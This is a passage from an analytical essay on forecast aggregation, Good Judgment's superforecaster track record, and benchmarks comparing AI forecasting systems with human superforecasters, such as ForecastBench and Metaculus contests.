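Tetlock's experience partly matches this reasoning. He said that extremizing often made the ordinary crowd almost as accurate as the superforecasters, but that the project typically didn't use it on superforecasters, who know one another's arguments. Kahneman asked whether it would then be better to keep superforecasters apart and extremize their forecasts. Tetlock answered that even combining several superforecaster teams that barely communicated brought little benefit. Mellers explained that superforecasters together know far more than the crowd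 does and share what they know. Kahneman still found the result odd, but perhaps each team already had most of the useful information, so combining teams added little.

Hatch's figure of 10 to 20 points therefore probably doesn't apply to his own company's superforecasters, who have already read each other's reasons. Most of his description also fits the algorithm's other steps better than it fits extremizing, because averaging and weighting reduce noise, while extremizing amplifies any that remains.

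The project's most successful formula also treats dissenters very differently from Hatch's median. According to Mellers and colleagues, it averaged the logarithms of the odds, then applied an exponent estimated from data. It also discounted old forecasts and gave more weight to people who had good records or put in more effort. With equal weights and no exponent, the five merger forecasts combine to 49%, below both their median and their mean, because 5% means odds of 1 to 19 and long odds count heavily on a logarithmic scale. Weighting by record reduces a dissenter's influence if that person is usually wrong. The formula beat the simple mean of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%, though some of that gap may come from better forecasters, training and teamwork.

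A formula that won one tournament may not be the best elsewhere. In *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026), 129 research teams submitted methods for combining forecasts in four domains over six months. According to the paper's full title, the results challenge "the predictability of wisdom of the crowd forecast aggregation".

### Bias and noise

Hatch told Manifold in 2020 that "great new research" by Kahneman and Tetlock had drawn attention to noise, error from scatter in people's judgments that is unrelated to the outcome. Much of the earlier attention had gone to bias, which leans consistently in one direction, as overconfidence does.

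In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää presents a statistical model that he published with Tetlock, Mellers and a fourth colleague in 2021, six years after the book. He explains the terms by having a forecaster estimate the probability that two flips of a fair coin both land heads, which is 25% without further information. The scores below follow from his examples.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
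|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 25% | 0.188 |
| Information: sees the first flip | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Bias: thinks heads has a 60% chance | 36% | 0.200 |
| Noise: sees an unrelated coin and thinks it is the first flip | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.250 |

The noisy forecaster does worst on her own but improves the most when her forecast is averaged with others. If a hundred people each watch a different unrelated coin, their average forecast will be close to 25% and its expected score will be 0.188, the same as the base rate's. Averaging doesn't help a hundred people who all think heads has a 60% chance, because they all forecast 36%, and their average still scores 0.200.

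Satopää and his colleagues applied the model to the tournament data, comparing forecasters with and without probability training, people in teams with people working alone, and superforecasters with everyone else. They estimated how much of each improvement came from less bias, less noise or more information. For forecasts made 30 days ahead, noise reduction mattered most. Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, though the researchers hadn't designed it to do that. Teamwork and selecting superforecasters improved accuracy through all three, but the reduction in bias was clear only for teamwork. Across horizons of 1 to 60 days, bias mattered more early in a question, and information mattered more near the end. These estimates hold only if the model is roughly right to treat each forecaster as sampling relevant and irrelevant signals.

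This research gave Hatch a new explanation for a procedure he already used. He now calls the median a "very crude but effective noise reduction tool" and describes teamwork as a way to sort useful information from noise before anyone combines the forecasts. He goes too far when he says that all the errors in a big crowd cancel out, because only the noise does.

Hatch's example of noise is also a poor fit. He picks the economist Nouriel Roubini, nicknamed Dr. Doom, who he says always predicts a global collapse. According to Hatch, Roubini said in February 2020 that rising oil prices would cause a downturn, and a month later cited falling oil prices as support for the same forecast. Hatch says such collapses happen about once every 20 years. A forecaster who put the chance of collapse at 100% every year would therefore have an upward bias of 95 points. The forecast would contain no information,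 because it would be the same in good years and bad. But it would also have no scatter, so in the model's terms it would have no noise.

Hatch may mean that a forecaster who always predicts a crash is noise to someone reading the headlines, or that pundits' errors, including this forecaster's, point in different directions. But adding more pundits who always predict a crash won't improve the average, because their errors all point the same way.

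### A bias that survives a million forecasts

A Tel Aviv University study published in PNAS in October 2026 shows this on a much larger scale. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), Michael Gilead's team analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts, covering ten years and twelve fields, from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold (the prediction market, not the podcast). Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, gives the main result as events with a forecast of p% happening about p% of the time. Calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life, and later gains in accuracy came mostly from better resolution.

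But the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Each of these forecasts already combined many people's judgments. If their errors had been purely random, they would have leaned neither way over so many questions. The result doesn't explain why people lean the same way or show that Hatch's teams share the bias.

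Errors in opposite directions can also make the overall record look better than its parts. Suppose conflicts with a forecast of 30% happen 20% of the time, and election events with the same forecast happen 40% of the time. With equal numbers of each, 30% of the events happen overall, and the platform looks perfectly calibrated. Extremizing with a = 2 would turn the 30% into 15.5%, which is closer to the actual rate for conflicts but farther from the rate for election events. Hatch says an algorithm can correct a known bias, but here it would have to lower the forecasts for conflicts and raise those for election events.

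## How accurate superforecasters have been, and how AI compares

The tournament is the strongest part of the superforecasters' record, because the government wrote the questions and set the targets in advance. IARPA wanted teams to beat the unweighted average of a crowd by 20% in the first year, rising to 50% in the fourth. Tetlock says the Good Judgment Project beat the fourth-year target every year, starting with the first. According to the book, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Kokotajlo, who quotes the passage, concludes that "60% better" means a Brier score 60% lower. For example, if the control group had scored 0.20, the project would have scored 0.08.

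The margins over rival teams are weaker evidence. Tetlock blames the other teams' results on mismanagement, and beating a badly run team doesn't prove much about a method. The book puts the margins at 30 to 70%, while Good Judgment's own account, which Longterm Wiki's *The First Championship Season* reproduces, gives 35 to 72% for the simple median of the superforecasters' forecasts. IARPA dropped the rivals after the second year, so there was no such comparison in the last two years.

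Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If their success had been only luck, about 2% would have made the top 2% again. Hatch told Manifold that the first group of superforecasters stayed ahead of the groups that joined later. Working in elite teams explains some of this, but accuracy persisted among ordinary volunteers too. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

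### The 30% edge over intelligence analysts

One of Manifold's hosts repeated the best-known claim about superforecasters, that they beat CIA analysts by 30% without access to classified material. The figure goes back to a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who wrote that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst who could read secret intercepts.

The study people usually cite for this came later. Seth Goldstein of IARPA and his colleagues compared forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and found an advantage of 34.7%. Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, point out that fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, and they don't know what he had seen.

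Goldstein's study compared an internal prediction market, where analysts traded, with the project's best formula for combining forecasts from superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, so it wasn't a direct comparison of superforecasters with analysts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the consultancy Arb Research, technicalities and Yagudin (2022) argue that the formula explains part of the gap. When the project's volunteers traded in their own market, they did about as well as the analysts. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The volunteers pulled ahead only with the formula, and nobody applied the same formula to the analysts. The researchers also picked the formula after seeing the results, although several other formulas came within 2% of it.

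Good Judgment's answer is indirect. In the tournament's last year, superforecasters had their own market, and the company's chief data scientist found no significant difference in accuracy between that market and the formula. Since the formula had beaten the analysts a year earlier, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler treat this as the closest available comparison. However, it combines results from two different years, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the market and the formula were equally accurate.

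Volunteers reading public news kept up with people who had secret information, which is still impressive. But the result may not tell us much about expertise. A commenter on the Arb review, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, noted that a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the ruble. He also cited research showing that people give secret information too much weight.

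The company has become more careful about the claim. In 2021, Karvetski still wrote that superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than the analysts. By March 2026, the track-record page, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*, credited the margin to "Good Judgment" instead of superforecasters. The page still gives the comparison as one with analysts rather than with their market.

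### The public and the experts

Karvetski's comparison with the public is the main evidence from the years after the tournament. He works for the company, and he scored the two groups only on days when both superforecasters and users of its public site, Good Judgment Open, had answered the same question. Halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale, the scores were:

| | Superforecasters | Public site | Superforecasters' advantage |
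|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 0.083 | 0.130 | 35.9% |
| Combined forecast | 0.073 | 0.098 | 25.1% |

The average individual superforecaster was more accurate than the public's combined forecast. The comparison matched forecasts by day so that neither group benefited from later news. But superforecasters put in much more effort, and some of the gap may come from their paying closer attention. On average, they answered 25 of the 108 questions and made almost 11 forecasts on each, while members of the public answered fewer than three and made 2.8 forecasts on each.

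Hatch told Thoman that experts tend to overestimate the probability of events in their own field, and that a crowd of skilled forecasters is a better source. The few direct tests give limited support to the second claim. In the best study that technicalities and Yagudin found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. They found only one comparison of a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished one in which the forecasters did about 3% better. In a later test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists were equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025.

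Hatch said in reply to the Arb review that forecasters and experts should work together wherever possible. This position is easier to defend than the claim that forecasters are better than experts. The tests suggest that a good forecaster can match an expert, which is useful to a client who can't find an expert.

### When conditions change fast

Hatch thinks superforecasters have the greatest advantage when conditions change, because forecasters who aren't tied to a model notice the change sooner. He told Thoman that experts and AI both rely on models built from past data, which work well until conditions change. His main example is Covid-19. On Manifold he said that in January 2020, superforecasters expected the number of cases to reach six digits by March, which it did. He told Thoman that most experts were saying the virus would be contained, and that superforecasters expected a vaccine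 far sooner than the experts did.

These may have been excellent forecasts, but Hatch doesn't give the probabilities or name the experts, so nobody can score them. The first also didn't require abandoning models. About 10,000 cases had been confirmed worldwide by the end of January, and if that count doubled every week, it would pass 100,000 in a little over three weeks. A simple model of exponential growth would have given the right answer, while a forecaster who started from the base rate of new viruses that spread around the world might have missed it. The first step of Hatch's own method also relies on past data.

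His company, Good Judgment, also likes to cite its forecasts about the US Federal Reserve. Its *Not So Fast* reports that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung toward an end to the Fed's interest rate increases. The superforecasters barely changed their forecast, and they were right. In September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates.

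The September forecast gave the superforecasters only a slightly better score than the market. If the market was at 92%, it scored 0.006 and the superforecasters scored 0. Saying 100% instead of 92% improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 96%, and a surprise would have given the superforecasters the worst possible score, 1. The Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and the outcome of many is close to certain by the time they start. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have "consistently beaten the market" on these decisions, but it would take years of meetings to distinguish skill from luck.

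In the January 2020 crisis, the right response to dramatic news was to change a forecast a lot, while in the March 2023 crisis it was to leave the forecast alone. Hatch's theory can explain both successes afterward, but a forecaster can't use it to work out which response the next crisis needs. A proper test would define the periods of upheaval in advance and score every forecast made during them.

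It would also have to include the misses. Besides the 2016 US election, Hatch mentioned on Manifold that superforecasters had leaned the wrong way on Brexit. In December 2024, he told Thoman that superforecasters put the chance of a blanket US tariff at perhaps 10%. The following April, the Trump administration imposed a 10% tariff on imports from nearly every country, with exemptions for some goods. The forecast scores 0.81 if that counts as a blanket tariff and 0.01 if the exemptions disqualify it.

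When the public is badly wrong, superforecasters tend to be wrong too, but less so. On days when the public site's users were completely wrong, Karvetski found that the superforecasters' average score was equivalent to giving 78% to the wrong outcome. He also found that their lead grew as the public's errors grew, which seems to support Hatch's theory. However, picking the days when one group did badly will make almost any other group look better.

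### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

In the same interview with Thoman, Hatch said that no AI model had beaten the superforecasters and the best trailed them by 20%. That figure is now out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasts. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

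ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes "market" questions from forecasting platforms. AI had matched superforecasters on the dataset questions by May. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before. Cassi's system works somewhat like one of Hatch's teams. It splits the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives a final number.

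"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A larger set of questions might reveal a real difference in either direction.

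By October, the gap was tiny. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores on an index where perfect foresight earns 100 and always saying 50% earns 50. Superforecasters had 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. His description implies this formula:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The superforecasters' 68.9 therefore corresponds to a Brier score of 0.0967, and the AI systems' 68.8 to 0.0973. To get 68.9, a forecaster would need to say 89% and be right 89% of the time, although Harford thinks that scores like these are closer to guesswork than to perfection.

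The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a reference forecaster, such as an older model, answers both sets. It scores 0.12 on the 2024 questions, where the superforecasters score 0.08, and 0.14 on the 2026 questions, where a new AI scores 0.10. The superforecasters and the new AI both beat the reference by 0.04, so the adjustment rates them equally, even though the AI's raw score is worse.

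This works only if the older model, used as the reference, is equally good in both years. If it did worse in 2026 because its knowledge was out of date, the new questions would look harder than they were. If it had scored 0.12 with up-to-date knowledge, the AI's real advantage would be 0.02, half the superforecasters'. The institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

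### Hatch's case for a direct contest

The blog Astral Codex Ten argued in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best people and the best AI systems were too close to tell apart. Hatch then set out his objections in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. He points out that ForecastBench is the only leaderboard that compares AI with superforecasters, that its human forecasts are two years old, and that the newer models have answered none of the questions those forecasts covered. He regards claims that AI has overtaken superforecasters as "interesting hypotheses" until people and AI answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information and scoring rules. He says he has invited the leading AI companies to such a contest and heard nothing back.

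He also rejects other skilled forecasters as substitutes for superforecasters. He argues that superforecasting is a team process, and that candidates must answer at least 100 questions on Good Judgment Open before his company will consider them. He adds that no leaderboard measures the work of writing a useful question. He expects AI to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions stable, but says nobody has run a direct contest on hard cases such as geopolitics, policy and emerging technology. "Superforecaster", he notes, is his company's trademark. He therefore has a commercial reason to distinguish superforecasters from other skilled forecasters, and any contest with certified superforecasters depends largely on his company's cooperation.

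Hatch is right about the missing overlap, and the difficulty adjustment only partly makes up for it. *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and updated little, so their results would understate what a team can do. But the benchmark uses the median of their forecasts, so they already benefited from aggregation. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that comparing one model with a crowd's median was unfair to the model.

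Good Judgment also relays a superforecaster's objection that, with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. If twenty systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64%. Luck could explain a single winner such as Cassi's system. It is a less convincing explanation for the dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in July's preliminary results, although entries that face the same questions can all be lucky together.

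A more serious worry is that a model can score well on market questions by copying the market price it is shown. *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest.

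Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, tested instead whether a forecast contains information that the price lacks. Leading models added almost nothing, while the superforecasters in the one available human round added at least ten times as much. This result is compatible with Dominus's, because a forecast can be less accurate than the price and still improve accuracy when combined with it. It is the best evidence for Hatch's view that people contribute something of their own, though it comes from a single round in 2024 and covers general-purpose models rather than specialized systems like Cassi's.

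### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, already runs contests in which people and AI answer the same questions. In one series, a team of ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", faces a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the Pros. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won.

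| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot. In July 2026, *Not So Fast* cited this series as evidence that people were winning "by a large margin". That was true of the 2025 results, but the spring results, published in September, showed that the lead had almost disappeared.

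The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, AI held first place and five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people. He calls these contests exhibitions rather than strict tests, and one season does involve a lot of luck. Preseen's spring entry had fallen to about 40th early in the summer.

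Neither contest meets Hatch's conditions, because the people in them don't compete as certified superforecasters working in his company's teams. But Cup questions have included who would win elections in Nepal and whether the US would attack Iran, so people and AI have competed directly on geopolitics. To keep his position, Hatch has to argue that his teams are much better than the Pros, which may be true but also needs evidence.

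By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concluded that AI equals or beats top human performance on standard questions. He is less sure about conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens first. In a test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse at these, and the researchers he spoke to thought it still trailed the best superforecasters. Hatch's clients often need answers to conditional questions, and his example is whether sending a carrier group to the South China Sea would help. But superforecasters haven't shown much skill at them either, because only one branch happens. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with a computer strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one decision changed.

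Both people and AI have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench mark by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI matched that mark within months. Alexander says that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical puzzles, during 2026. AI did solve one, so that forecast scores 0.90.

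Hatch's advice to combine people and AI doesn't depend on which is ahead today. If AI gives an event a 60% chance, a team gives it 80%, and it happens, they score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Their combined forecast of 70% scores a better 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the combined forecast also beats their average score by 0.01. So when the two are equally accurate overall, averaging helps whenever they disagree. But if AI gets far enough ahead, an equal average will be worse than AI alone. For events that happen 90% of the time, an AI that forecasts 90% has an expected score of 0.09. Averaging its forecast with a team's forecast of 70% worsens the expected score to 0.10.
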